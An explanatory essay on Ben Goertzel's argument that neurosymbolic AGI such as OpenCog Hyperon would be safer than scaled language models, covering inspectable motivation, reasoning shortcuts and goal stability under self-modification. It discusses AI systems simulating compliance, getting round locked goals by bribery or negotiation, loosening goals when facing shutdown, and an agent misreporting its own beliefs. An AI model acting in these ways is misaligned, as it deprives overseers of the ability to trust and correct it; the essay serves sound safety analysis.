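# Ben Goertzel's Case That Neurosymbolic AGI Would Be Safer Than Scaled-Up Language Models

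## What does Goertzel propose to build instead of a bigger language model?

Ben Goertzel, who trained as a mathematician, has worked since the early 1990s on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with cognitive abilities at least as broad as a human's. He edited the 2005 book that popularised the term, has organised the field's annual research conference since 2006, and in 2017 founded SingularityNET, which builds decentralised infrastructure for AI. His current design, OpenCog Hyperon, is an open-source framework built around a shared store of explicit facts, programs and goals, with neural networks attached as parts. Researchers call this kind of system neurosymbolic because it combines neural networks with symbolic knowledge and reasoning. Goertzel thinks a neurosymbolic AGI is more likely to turn out well for people than a scaled-up large language model (LLM), the kind of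 neural network behind today's chatbots, which learns to predict the next piece of a text.

Goertzel made the claim most directly in a 2025 essay, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book from the same year argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel's team wants Hyperon to be capable of "self-understanding, deep reflection, and moral agency". "This doesn't guarantee safety", he writes, but he thinks it makes good outcomes more likely than designs that pursue only a narrow reward. His examples are predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), maximising one company's profit and maximising one military's success. Of these, only next-token prediction concerns architecture. The other two depend on who runs the system, and a company or an army could run Hyperon too, which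 is partly why Goertzel argues separately for decentralised ownership.

An LLM stores what it knows in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network predicts text well. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is spread over many weights that also help store other facts, and researchers need experiments to find out where it is. A symbolic system stores the same fact as a statement that a person or a program can look up, correct or delete.

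The difficulty with storing knowledge as explicit statements is obtaining them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reproduces at length a talk in which Goertzel recalled being put off the rule-based AI of the 1970s because coding all of human knowledge by hand seemed "absurd". He then tried self-organising systems, but found it very hard to get them to achieve anything, and so understood why the field had settled for rules. His designs since then have all tried to combine an explicit store of statements with processes that learn what to put in it.

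### From Webmind to Hyperon

Webmind, Goertzel's late-1990s New York company, tried to do this with a large population of software agents spread over the internet. Yudkowsky visited in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. By Goertzel's account, he also brought a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel later served for a time as Head of Research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and left in friendly disagreement.

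Webmind cycled through agents, each with its own functions, but the computers of the time were not powerful enough for it. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, instead cycled through cognitive processes such as logical inference, pattern mining and the allocation of attention, all working on one shared knowledge base, the Atomspace. The team made the change so that the system would run efficiently on ordinary hardware. The shared knowledge base also matters for safety, because it gives an inspector one place to look.

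In 2008 the developers released large parts of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. Volunteers extended it, but it ran slowly and was hard to use. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, OpenCog could not keep up with the networks. Around 2020 several developers concluded that they should rebuild nearly everything, and the rebuilt system is called Hyperon.

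Much of Goertzel's current safety case dates from the OpenCog years. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee a "Friendly" AGI, Yudkowsky's term for one that acts with human benefit in mind. They proposed nine measures to make one more likely, though they thought it impossible to estimate how much more likely. These include teaching the AGI ethics in stages, keeping its early self-improvement slow with people closely involved, and developing AGI sooner rather than later, before groups with no interest in ethics can build it by brute force.

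One of the nine is an explicit system of goals. Goertzel and Pitt argued that "goal" is a loose description when applied to people, who drop goals, hold conflicting ones, and often misjudge which they are pursuing. An AGI could have its top goals written down, derive subgoals from them, and devote a significant share of its activity to them (OpenCog left the rest for "spontaneous" behaviour). Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that writing a goal into a system "provides no guarantee" that the system will pursue it, because other processes in the system may work against that goal.

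They still preferred explicit goals because copying human motivation looked worse to them. Humans are not consistently ethical, they tend to abuse unchecked power, and nobody can predict how human-like motivation would change in a far more intelligent mind or a different body. They also acknowledged the counterargument that the human brain at least has a record of moderately decent behaviour, while a less brain-like AGI has none. Both arguments compare explicit goals with a copy of human motivation. Today's kind of LLM did not exist in 2012, so the case for explicit goals needs more work before it shows that they are better than a trained language model.

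Goertzel and Pitt claimed less for open code than their title suggests. Public code lets outsiders find flaws, and a secretive elite can fall to defectors, coups or its own ambitions. But malevolent groups could also copy an open project and build something terrible. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and declined to argue for it rigorously.

They also noticed a drawback of explicit knowledge that still affects the whole programme. If a society of AGIs is to keep its members in line, each needs to be able to read the others' minds, which is easier when their knowledge is explicit. The ideal would be a system like Cyc, a long-running project that stores common sense as formal logic. But they added that most AGI researchers doubt anything so explicit can reach advanced AGI on feasible hardware. OpenCog therefore combined logical statements with network-like representations,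 which are harder to read but which they hoped would make it more capable.

### How the Atomspace and MeTTa work

The Atomspace is a kind of graph. In an ordinary graph, nodes stand for things and each link joins two nodes. *ELI5*, a beginner's guide to Hyperon from Mindplex, a magazine that SingularityNET spun off, uses the example of a social network, with users as nodes and friendships as links. In the Atomspace, a link can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. For example, "Tom doubts that Sophia is a robot" is a link whose target is the link "Sophia is a robot". Hyperon's developers call this structure a metagraph, and they call both nodes and links atoms. An atom can carry a type, such as "number" or "person", and a weight, such as the probability that a statement is true.

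MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, works on this store by matching patterns. Suppose the store contains the statements "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot". A query consists of a statement with a gap, such as "x is a robot", and a template for the answer. The interpreter, which runs MeTTa code, compares the query with the stored statements, finds a match when x is Sophia, and copies "Sophia" into the template.

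Stored entries can also have gaps, which lets the system make inferences through lookup. For example, x is the gap in the entry "If x is human, x is mortal." Given a query about what follows from Socrates being human, the system replaces x with Socrates and returns that Socrates is mortal.

Rules can also take the form of equations. To evaluate an expression, the interpreter searches for an equation whose left side fits, substitutes the right side, and repeats until nothing more fits. An example from Goertzel and colleagues needs four entries, here in plain English:

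1. Fritz croaks.
2. Fritz eats flies.
3. Something is a frog if it croaks and eats flies.
4. Something is green if it is a frog.

When asked whether Fritz is green, the interpreter uses entry 4 to reduce the question to whether Fritz is a frog, then entry 3 to reduce that to whether Fritz croaks and eats flies. Entries 1 and 2 confirm both, so the answer is "true". If asked the same question about Sam, who appears in none of the four entries, the interpreter returns the part it could not resolve, whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false". If asked who is green, it returns Fritz.

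Anyone who doubts the conclusion about Fritz can list its premises, 1 to 4, and challenge any that seem wrong, perhaps starting with 4. An LLM can also write out reasons for its answer, but they may not be what produced it. The symbolic program doesn't record its premises automatically either. When run as above, it returns only the word "true". To keep the premises, a programmer has to write a query whose answer template includes the rule and the facts along with the conclusion, and then add the result to the store. MeTTa makes this easy.

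Most knowledge is uncertain, and this is where the weights come in. Hyperon's reasoning engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws weighted conclusions from weighted premises. Elementary probability shows what one such step involves. Say the store gives a probability of 0.8 that Fritz is a frog, and 0.9 that a frog is green. Then

$$P(\text{green}) = P(\text{green}\mid\text{frog})\,P(\text{frog}) + P(\text{green}\mid\text{not frog})\,P(\text{not frog})$$

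The formula also needs the chance that something other than a frog is green. If that is 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The system can then add "Fritz is green" to the Atomspace with a weight of 0.74 and use it as a premise for the next step. A reader can still list what went into the conclusion, but the list now includes a background rate that people wouldn't normally mention in conversation. Checking the list after a few hundred such steps would take a lot of work.

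MeTTa keeps its programs in the same store as its facts. Entry 4 is a rule that the interpreter runs, and it is also an atom that a query can find. Since the language has functions for adding and removing atoms, a program can look up entry 4, delete it, and replace it with "something is green if it is a frog or a lettuce", which changes how the program behaves from then on. Potapov gives this as a main reason for inventing a new language, since Hyperon could run rules written in Python but could not reason about them. A program can change anything else in the store the same way, including goals, so Goertzel also needs to explain how good goals would survive such changes.

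Adam Vandervorst, one of Hyperon's developers, points out that a program can be explicit without being readable. He takes a one-line arithmetic definition of a number's successor and renames its symbols so that it appears to be about having and making money. The interpreter would run it as before, but a human reader would learn nothing from it, or something false. MeTTa has almost no fixed vocabulary, and programs can introduce new names while they run. Vandervorst proposes better editing software that would look up and display what each symbol does. That software would be indispensable for understanding a system that coins its own concepts as it learns.

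### Where the language model goes

Hyperon still uses neural networks. MeTTa allows "grounded" atoms, which wrap data or code from outside the store and can hold anything from a decimal number to a whole neural network. Goertzel and colleagues also describe giving an LLM the same interface as the Atomspace. A translation layer turns a pattern query into a question in ordinary language or relates it to the network's internal activity, and the answer comes back in a form the rest of the system can use. They call a network connected in this way a "neural lobe", and one Hyperon system could have several.

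An alternative design keeps the LLM at the centre and gives it a symbolic memory to read and write. Potapov expects quick results from such hybrids but doubts they will lead to human-level AGI, even with an advanced knowledge graph. He would rather treat LLMs as something like reflexes or skills, controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning.

A medical assistant might have a stored rule against disclosing patients' records. If the LLM is the hub, it receives the rule as more text in its input, and its weights determine whether the reply follows it. In a Hyperon-style design, the LLM might draft the reply, and a process outside the LLM would check the draft against the rule before it was sent. This check would be a real safety benefit, but it works on atoms, so something has to translate the draft into atoms first. If a neural network does the translating and misses that a paragraph identifies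 a patient, the rule is never applied. Wrapping the network in a grounded atom also doesn't make the network easier to read. Vandervorst notes that queries cannot inspect the definition of a grounded atom as they can that of an ordinary one.

Goertzel has kept to this division of labour. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), he accepted that transformers, the type of network that LLMs use, might be a key component of an AGI, but "not even the main architecture". Some of his earlier reasons for that view are out of date. The 2023 paper listed the multi-step reasoning behind new mathematical theorems as difficult for LLMs, which no longer holds for later models. His argument for putting explicit memory and goals in charge does not depend on that judgement.

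### What existed by late 2026

The 2023 paper described a system still under construction. Its distributed Atomspace, which spreads over many machines, existed as a proof of concept on five servers, with 300 million atoms and some simple algorithms. The developers found the response times encouraging. Potapov required the metagraph to grow until it held at least as much information as an LLM takes in, and the LLMs of that year had trained on trillions of tokens. Atoms and tokens are different units, but the system was clearly far from that scale. Potapov named a second obstacle, the brittleness of symbolic systems with hand-written rules, and considered the best way around both obstacles an open question.

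SingularityNET and its partners later unveiled a packaged release, "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1", at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, Robotics & Automation News reported. Goertzel said in an announcement from the ASI Alliance, the group of decentralised AI projects he heads, that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, and that the framework still needed work.

By 2026 Goertzel could list many parts: the Atomspace, MeTTa, the probabilistic reasoning engine, a mechanism for allocating attention, evolutionary learning programs, and OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that joins an LLM to Hyperon's memory and reasoning. He described the infrastructure as existing "in early but scalable form". His colleagues were still building the full cognitive architecture on top of it. The organisation meant to deploy it, OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"),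 was also still being built. It was to have a foundation to govern the mission and the open code, and a commercial arm, and Goertzel was recruiting for both. He thought human-level AGI was possible within 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48.

Goertzel's own account of the design implies that working parts are only weak evidence that the whole will work. He writes that the big gain in intelligence comes "only when all the parts are effectively working together", and the self-understanding and moral agency he hopes for would presumably have to wait for that too. Later that year, after the AGI-26 conference, he explained in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* why assembling everything at once is not a realistic way to get there. Each component needs adjustment before it works at practical scale, and adjusting dozens of them together in one agent "becomes an intractable global optimization problem".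 He proposed to start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, measure them on a battery of tests, and improve them step by step under human guidance. The safety claim of 2025 therefore concerns a machine that nobody has yet been able to test, and his plan for building it now begins with agents that contain an LLM.

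## How would people read and steer such a system's values and reasoning?

The most concrete design so far is for conversational agents. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes an agent that stores its goals, needs and settings as explicit values, called its motivational state, and consults them before it produces any words. Most LLM agents have no such record, and whatever motivates them is implicit in their prompts or training. Mikeda and Goertzel want motivation to be an "inspectable control structure", not just something the agent can describe in words.

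### From needs to an action

The design combines two earlier ones. OpenPsi, which descends from a psychological theory of how needs drive behaviour, supplies the needs and their effects. MetaMo supplies the overall framework, which represents motivation as goals and modulators (settings for how the agent thinks). These are updated in two steps, as the agent first interprets its situation and then decides what to do. MetaMo also places two "overgoals" above the ordinary goals. Individuation favours continuity and safety limits, while transcendence favours exploration and change. A mathematical condition on the updates would keep small disturbances from growing into large ones. Mikeda and Goertzel add the needs themselves to the goals and modulators, along with the agent's models of the world, itself and the user.

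The need vector is a list of numbers, one for each of the agent's needs. These include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation and affinity with the user, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety bounds), nurturing, and aesthetic coherence. The agent tries to keep each one within a target range, much as a body regulates its temperature. Mikeda and Goertzel chose target ranges over maximising because an agent that maximised nurturing forever would be a "pathological caretaker".

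The needs determine what the agent pursues, and six modulators determine how:

- Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant tone of its thinking.
- Arousal is its speed and readiness to act.
- Dominance is its tendency to approach or avoid.
- Resolution level trades detail against speed.
- Focus is how firmly it holds to its current goals, and how confident it must be before asserting something.
- Exteroception is the balance between attending to the user and reflecting.

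The agent computes all six from its needs. A "teaching mode" would be a combination of them, such as high resolution with moderate dominance and raised focus.

Each turn of conversation passes through ten stages. Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate them with CompanionAgent, a guide to meditation, when a student opens a session in distress:

1. **Perception:** The agent picks out signs of distress and recalls recent sessions.
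2. **Need estimation:** Pressure from nurturing, affinity and competence rises sharply. Legitimacy stays normal.
3. **Modulation:** Arousal, resolution and exteroception go up, while dominance and focus stay moderate.
4. **Feeling:** The agent labels this combination "concern".
5. **Appraisal:** It tags the situation as distress and as an emotional opening.
6. **Candidate generation:** It lists possible actions, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent. Logical inference, memory and an LLM all contribute to the list.
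7. **Scoring and selection:** A fast path favours empathising. A slower path, which weighs every goal, favours empathising and then guiding the breath. The blend of the two settles on the second option.
8. **Execution:** Only now does the agent produce words.
9. **Outcome evaluation:** The agent compares the change in its needs with the change it expected, and adjusts how readily it will choose this action in similar situations.
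10. **Governor blending:** The agent moves only part of the way to its new state, so that one turn cannot change it abruptly.

The agent's actions are "typed", meaning that each belongs to one of a fixed list of kinds. The log can then record an action such as "EmpathizeThenClarify" with the needs behind it, and someone who asks why the agent responded as it did can start with that entry instead of the probabilities of individual tokens. The log also records deliberate silence, which would look the same as a crash in an ordinary chatbot.

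Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments. They illustrate two agents with short narratives and present the paper as a synthesis rather than "a complete implemented system". The list of modulators isn't settled, and they explain what candidate generation should produce more fully than how it would work. They concede that their representation of values and legitimacy remains "underformalized", which is a large gap in a design that people would use to read and steer an agent's values.

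### An invented example

The second stage turns needs into urges with a formula:

$$u = \omega \cdot \phi(t - n)$$

Here ω is the weight of the need, t its target and n its current level. (Mikeda and Goertzel call n a deficit, but the formula only makes sense if n is a level.) They ask only that φ be nonlinear, for instance S-shaped, so that small gaps create little pressure and large gaps a lot. One function of that kind is

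$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(x - 0.5)}}$$

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a user asks a research agent to download a dataset from a colleague's locked folder. The agent estimates that legitimacy is 0.6 below its target and competence is 0.3 below its target.

| Need | Weight | Gap | φ(gap) | Urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 2 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Competence | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

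Suppose the agent acts on its strongest urge, which is roughly how the fast path works. Legitimacy is the strongest at first, so the agent asks whether the user has permission. If the user then shows written permission and the legitimacy gap falls to 0.1, the legitimacy urge drops to about 0.04. Competence is now the strongest urge, so the agent downloads the data. Anyone with the table can follow both decisions.

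Operators can also change these weights. Cutting the weight on legitimacy from 2 to 0.1 lowers its original urge from 1.46 to about 0.07. Competence then has the stronger urge from the start, so the agent downloads the data without asking. An operator could reverse this by restoring the original weight, with no retraining. This gives operators real control, but they could just as easily use it to stop the agent from asking permission.

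The slow path is harder to steer than the example suggests. It scores each candidate action a by adding up contributions from the goals:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

For goal i with weight w, the C terms are the p considerations in favour of the action and the D terms are the objections. Mikeda and Goertzel want strong objections, especially about safety or legitimacy, to have "veto-like force". An objection of 1 reduces its own goal's contribution to zero but doesn't change the other goals' contributions, so a download that scores zero on legitimacy keeps its full competence score and could still be chosen. For a real veto, a designer would have to enter the objection under every goal. A few lines of algebra were enough to find this problem, which is a reason to write the rule down.

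Urgency also shifts weight from the slow path to the fast one, which deliberates very little. The design partly compensates by shifting weight back towards the slow path when there is ambiguity or a risk to legitimacy.

### What OmegaClaw remembers

Mikeda and Goertzel intend their motivational layer to run on a system like OmegaClaw, which already exists in an early form. Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET wrote the first version after Goertzel challenged him to use MeTTa to improve on OpenClaw, a popular LLM agent. OmegaClaw's control loop is about 200 lines long, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developers' guide from Fetch.ai. The agent has a working memory, a long-term memory and the Atomspace, and it can pass questions to two engines for reasoning under uncertainty. The LLM controls how the agent uses those engines, so reading the loop's code is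 not enough to predict what the agent will do.

An ordinary LLM agent keeps much of its current task in the context window, the text that the network can take in at once. Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as holding that material in separate "Context Frames", which contain the task's goals, hypotheses, plans, evidence and predictions, along with where each item came from. With such a record, a person could look up what the agent was trying to do on a given day and which evidence it relied on. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel writes that the first OmegaClaw agent, "Max Botnick", can itself reflect on, revise and reason over its symbolic memory, although its use of Hyperon's reasoning is still "rather light".

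### What "inspectable" can mean

People who call such a system inspectable may mean that people can read its records, that the records caused its behaviour, or that a person could review all of them. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

OmegaClaw's records are readable but can be wrong. Hammer once asked the agent, Max, to audit its beliefs about itself, and it wrote down seven. A colleague named Kevin then challenged them, and five turned out to be inflated, none of which Max's own audit had caught. Max also gave inconsistent accounts of the episode, crediting Kevin's challenge with exposing all five in one message and two in a later one. Goertzel concluded that audits must run on a schedule or come from outside, because an agent will never request an audit for an inconsistency it cannot see.

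An accurate record may also have had no effect on what the agent did. Mikeda and Goertzel require that the stored variables "causally constrain action selection", which can be checked by altering a variable and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In the invented example, the arithmetic guaranteed that it would. But in a running agent, an LLM helps propose the candidate actions before one is selected, and writes the reply afterwards. The entry "Clarify" limits the reply only as far as the LLM follows it, and a clarifying question can still contain someone's medical history.

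*Architectural Comparison*, an undated draft by OmegaClaw's developers, asks which of the agent's behaviours come from the symbolic tools and which from the LLM, the prompt or the persistent loop. One measure it proposes is how long the agent's chains of inference get with and without the symbolic tools. Goertzel similarly says that a new component that is "highly active but has no measurable causal effect" does not count as progress. When he wrote this, his team did not yet have the set of tests it needed to apply that standard.

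Mikeda and Goertzel also worry that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. They therefore ask for auditable records at several levels, covering states, actions, confidence and the limits on change. These would make deception harder to sustain, provided the process that learned to deceive doesn't also write all the records.

The number of items also makes such a system hard to read. The distributed Atomspace that Hyperon's developers had tested by 2023 held 300 million atoms. Someone who read one atom per second, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 42 years to read them all. In practice people would use queries, which are fast but find only what someone thought to ask about. The motivational state is more manageable, since its needs and modulators come to perhaps 15 numbers that would fit on one screen. But the agent calculates those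 numbers using its models of the world, itself and the user, which can be as large as its memory allows.

### A name does not supply a meaning

All of this assumes that the number called "legitimacy" measures legitimacy. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for making this kind of assumption. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He proposed replacing suggestive names with arbitrary ones. In his example, quoted in the essay *Truly Part of You*, a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" looks less impressive once "state of mind" becomes "G1073".

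Adam Vandervorst's renamed arithmetic program illustrates how bad names can hide what a program does, while McDermott worried that good names can make a program seem to do more than it does. If "legitimacy" is renamed G1073 in the invented example, the urge is still 1.46 and the agent still asks about permission. G1073 would be a measure of legitimacy if its level fell when a request really was improper and recovered when the problem went away. Whether that happens depends not on the formula but on the process that derives the gap of 0.6 from a conversation.

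### Right answers from wrong concepts

When a neural network learns to supply concepts to a set of rules, it usually looks at an image and reports concepts such as "red light" or "pedestrian", which the rules turn into an answer such as "stop". Training normally checks only the answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network gets the answers right with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

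A self-driving car might have a rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its neural network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still stop every time it should, so training has nothing to correct. The system would cite a red light if asked why it stopped for a pedestrian. Engineers might then reuse the network in a self-driving ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on, even though it was following its rules exactly.

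Marconato and colleagues measured the problem on frames from real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They tested DeepProbLog, a system that guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, using F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both false detections and missed ones. Trained only on the actions, the system scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. When they also trained it on labelled concepts, the concept score rose to 60.5 but the action score fell to 68.2, so anyone choosing between the two versions by their driving decisions would have picked the one with the lower concept score.

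More data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. On a small logic task, Marconato and colleagues gave three neurosymbolic methods every possible combination of inputs, and every accurate model of the standard design still learned a shortcut. Redesigning the models to work out each concept separately removed the shortcuts on this task, but not on a digit task where the training data left out most combinations. The main cause lies in the rules, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries. If two concepts can trade places without changing any answer, a model cannot learn from the answers which is which.

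This problem could also arise in the motivational architecture. CompanionAgent has 11 basic actions, and very different combinations of needs can lead to the same one, so a person who approves of "Clarify" hasn't confirmed that the agent chose it out of concern for legitimacy. The networks in the experiments above learned their concepts from the final answers, and Mikeda and Goertzel don't say that their need estimates would be learned that way. But the risk applies if anyone tunes the estimates by whether users liked the resulting actions.

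### If a language model supplies the 0.6

Mikeda and Goertzel leave the need estimator as a replaceable module. The LLM is the obvious candidate in an agent like OmegaClaw, where it already handles the dialogue. Suppose it misreads the request for the locked dataset and reports a legitimacy gap of 0.2 instead of 0.6. With the weight still at 2, the legitimacy urge is 0.09, which is lower than the competence urge of 0.12, so the agent downloads the data. Any estimate below about 0.22 has this effect. People could still read the agent's values and a complete log of correct calculations, but the judgement that decided the outcome would have happened inside the LLM.

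An LLM might still be a fairly good estimator. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) expect training on vast amounts of varied data to partly substitute for labelling concepts. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) found support for leaving recognition to a neural model and reasoning to a separate logical component. They used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to name the digits or shapes in a picture, and a fixed logical circuit to apply the rule. When the test pictures contained more objects than the training pictures, this combination was more accurate than vision-language models fine-tuned to do the whole task.

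The evidence on harder concepts is less encouraging. Marconato and colleagues' survey cites work in which language models, asked to invent concepts and programs for a task, gave accurate answers using poorly grounded symbols. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that systems tended to be less interpretable when their concept labels came from vision-language models than when the labels came from human experts.

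Goertzel's best reply is that an explicit design at least lets people find the mistake. An auditor can compare the 0.2 legitimacy estimate with the conversation, see that it is too low, and check a thousand others for the same error. Several estimators could also score each request, with a person reviewing it when they disagree. The survey describes a similar method, called bears, which trains several networks to learn different shortcuts so that their disagreements show which concepts the rules don't fully determine.

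Researchers can also reduce the shortcuts themselves. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a method that ties each output of the network to exactly one logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, training directly corrects the output responsible. The method significantly reduced shortcuts on tasks with handwritten digits. In one of these tasks, the network has no labelled sixes, only the rule that if an image looks like a nine when turned upside down, it is a six. The network can satisfy this rule without learning what a six is, by never reporting a nine in an upside-down image. Any safety rule carries the same danger. An agent could satisfy "refuse improper requests", for example, by never classifying a request as improper.

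In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) describe a network that compares each new image with labelled examples and assigns the concept whose examples are closest. On a task in which a system learns to recognise digits only from the sums of pairs, using this network with one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96. On real driving scenes, 126 labelled frames raised it only from 8 to 16, and the scores varied between runs by more than that gain. On a task with coloured shapes, the score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none.

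For Goertzel's programme, this suggests anchoring each need to a set of conversations that people have already rated. That should work best for needs whose ratings people agree on, as they do when labelling handwritten digits. It should work less well for legitimacy, because reasonable people would rate some requests very differently, and someone has to decide whose ratings the agent learns from.

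## Would good values survive when the system rewrites itself?

Suppose an agent's "legitimacy" number does measure legitimacy, and its operators are happy with the weight they gave it. MeTTa programs can rewrite anything in the Atomspace, so the agent could later change that weight or the rule that uses it. Even a small risk per change adds up. If, hypothetically, each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of leaving the agent's values intact, the chance that they would survive 1,000 independent rewrites would be about 37%. So an agent that often rewrites itself needs some way to repair damage to its goals, as well as ways to make damage rare.

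### Why Goertzel would not lock the goals

One safeguard is to make the goals impossible to change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejects this and three others: guardrails in the motivational system, a second AI that guards the first, and several AIs that watch one another. He expects a system's adaptable parts to find ways around its fixed ones. The system could also ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change the "unchangeable" parts. AI guardians would help only if their own motives were suitable. He also doubts that an exact copy of any human's goals would be coherent, because human values are ambiguous and keep changing.

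These are good reasons not to rely on locks for a superintelligence, but weaker reasons to leave them off an early system, which may not be capable enough to get around them.

Goertzel's alternative is to give the system a metagoal, a goal about its own goals, to pursue alongside its others. The metagoal could be goal stability, where the top-level goals hardly change, or "moderated goal evolution", where they change at a limited pace. A forerunner of this idea was GOLEM, a design for a self-modifying AI that was meant to keep its original goals. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel called GOLEM a possible path to provably safe AGI but too wasteful of computing power to be practical. Developers could try metagoals in the early systems they already have.

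### What a metagoal asks for

The simplest metagoal tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last:

$$d(G(t+N),\,G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t),\,G(t-N)), \qquad c < 1$$

Here G(t) is the set of goals at time t, N is the time between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If c is 0.8 and the first revision moves the goals by 0.1, the second must move them by less than 0.08, the third by less than 0.064, and so on. The total movement over any number of revisions stays below 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If the system obeyed this rule exactly, its goals would stay within a known distance of where they started, which is what its builders would want if the original goals were good.

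Goertzel expects the system to follow its metagoal only approximately. Because the system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and events keep disturbing it, he expects the changes to its goals to settle at a low "tremor" instead of vanishing. He describes the proofs as "roughly sketched" and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the disturbances might be stronger than the metagoal, or the measure d might leave out something important. If d compared only the wording of goals, an agent could keep the goal "help people" while changing what it counts as a person, and d would still be zero.

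In this first version the system cannot change the metagoal or d, so both are the kind of immutable parts Goertzel had just rejected. He therefore lets the system revise them too, provided that those revisions also shrink. The system must use the old measure to evaluate each new one, which should stop it from adopting a measure that makes a large change look small. But the rule now lasts only as long as following it remains one of the system's goals. Another of the seven failures is that self-modification gradually works around the metagoal.

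Moderated goal evolution guarantees less. One version limits each revision to some maximum size k, which slows change but doesn't limit how far the goals can eventually move. With k at 0.01, a hundred revisions could move the goals by 1, twice the limit in the earlier example. Goertzel accepts this, writing that a system's basic goals could "evolve radically and unpredictably over time" under moderated evolution. He thinks it would be foolish to expect a superintelligence to keep human-era goals in detail. For people who want particular values to survive, the main benefit of limiting each revision is having time to notice the change.

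The mathematics behind the speed limit is also less helpful. It relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous maps leave at least one point unmoved, but not that a system will reach that point. If you rotate a disc, the centre stays put while every other point keeps circling it. Goertzel answers that the system would search for rewrites that make it more stable, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself. That would take far more computing power than early AGIs are likely to have. He adds that such a system would have a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself. But a superintelligence could understand itself and still be too complex for people to understand.

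Goertzel expects real systems to combine several metagoals. In his example of a hybrid, a system that could not survive or grow under either kind of metagoal "could decide to set both of these ideas aside" and modify itself more adventurously. An operator's decision to shut the system down might count as such a case. The system would then be freer to change its goals just when people had decided that something was wrong with it.

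### What contraction does and doesn't guarantee

Mikeda and Goertzel use a related condition, taken from MetaMo, in their design for conversational agents. Let x and y be two possible motivational states, and let F be one full update:

$$d(F(x),\,F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x,y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c < 1$$

Each update shrinks the gap between the two states by the factor c, apart from a small allowance ε. With c = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and a starting distance of 1, the gap is at most 0.82 after one update and 0.676 after two. After n updates the bound is

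$$0.8^n + 0.1\,(1 - 0.8^n)$$

This is about 0.20 after ten updates and approaches 0.1. If something disturbs the agent, most of the effect fades, which is the kind of repair a self-modifying agent needs.

But the condition doesn't make the agent's destination a good one. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures an agent's compassion, and each update moves it a fifth of the way towards some resting value. Ignoring ε, ten updates would have these results:

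| Resting value | Agent that starts at 1 | Agent that starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Both rows satisfy the condition, and in both the starting value makes little difference by the end. In the second row, an agent that began with full compassion has lost most of it because of the contraction.

This is hard to reconcile with the advice Goertzel gave in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira. Goertzel described an "attractor basin" of compassionate AGIs, a set of starting points from which a system would settle into compassion. He said developers should "build a system inside that basin so it will converge to something nice". If the contraction held everywhere, there would be only one basin and the advice would be pointless.

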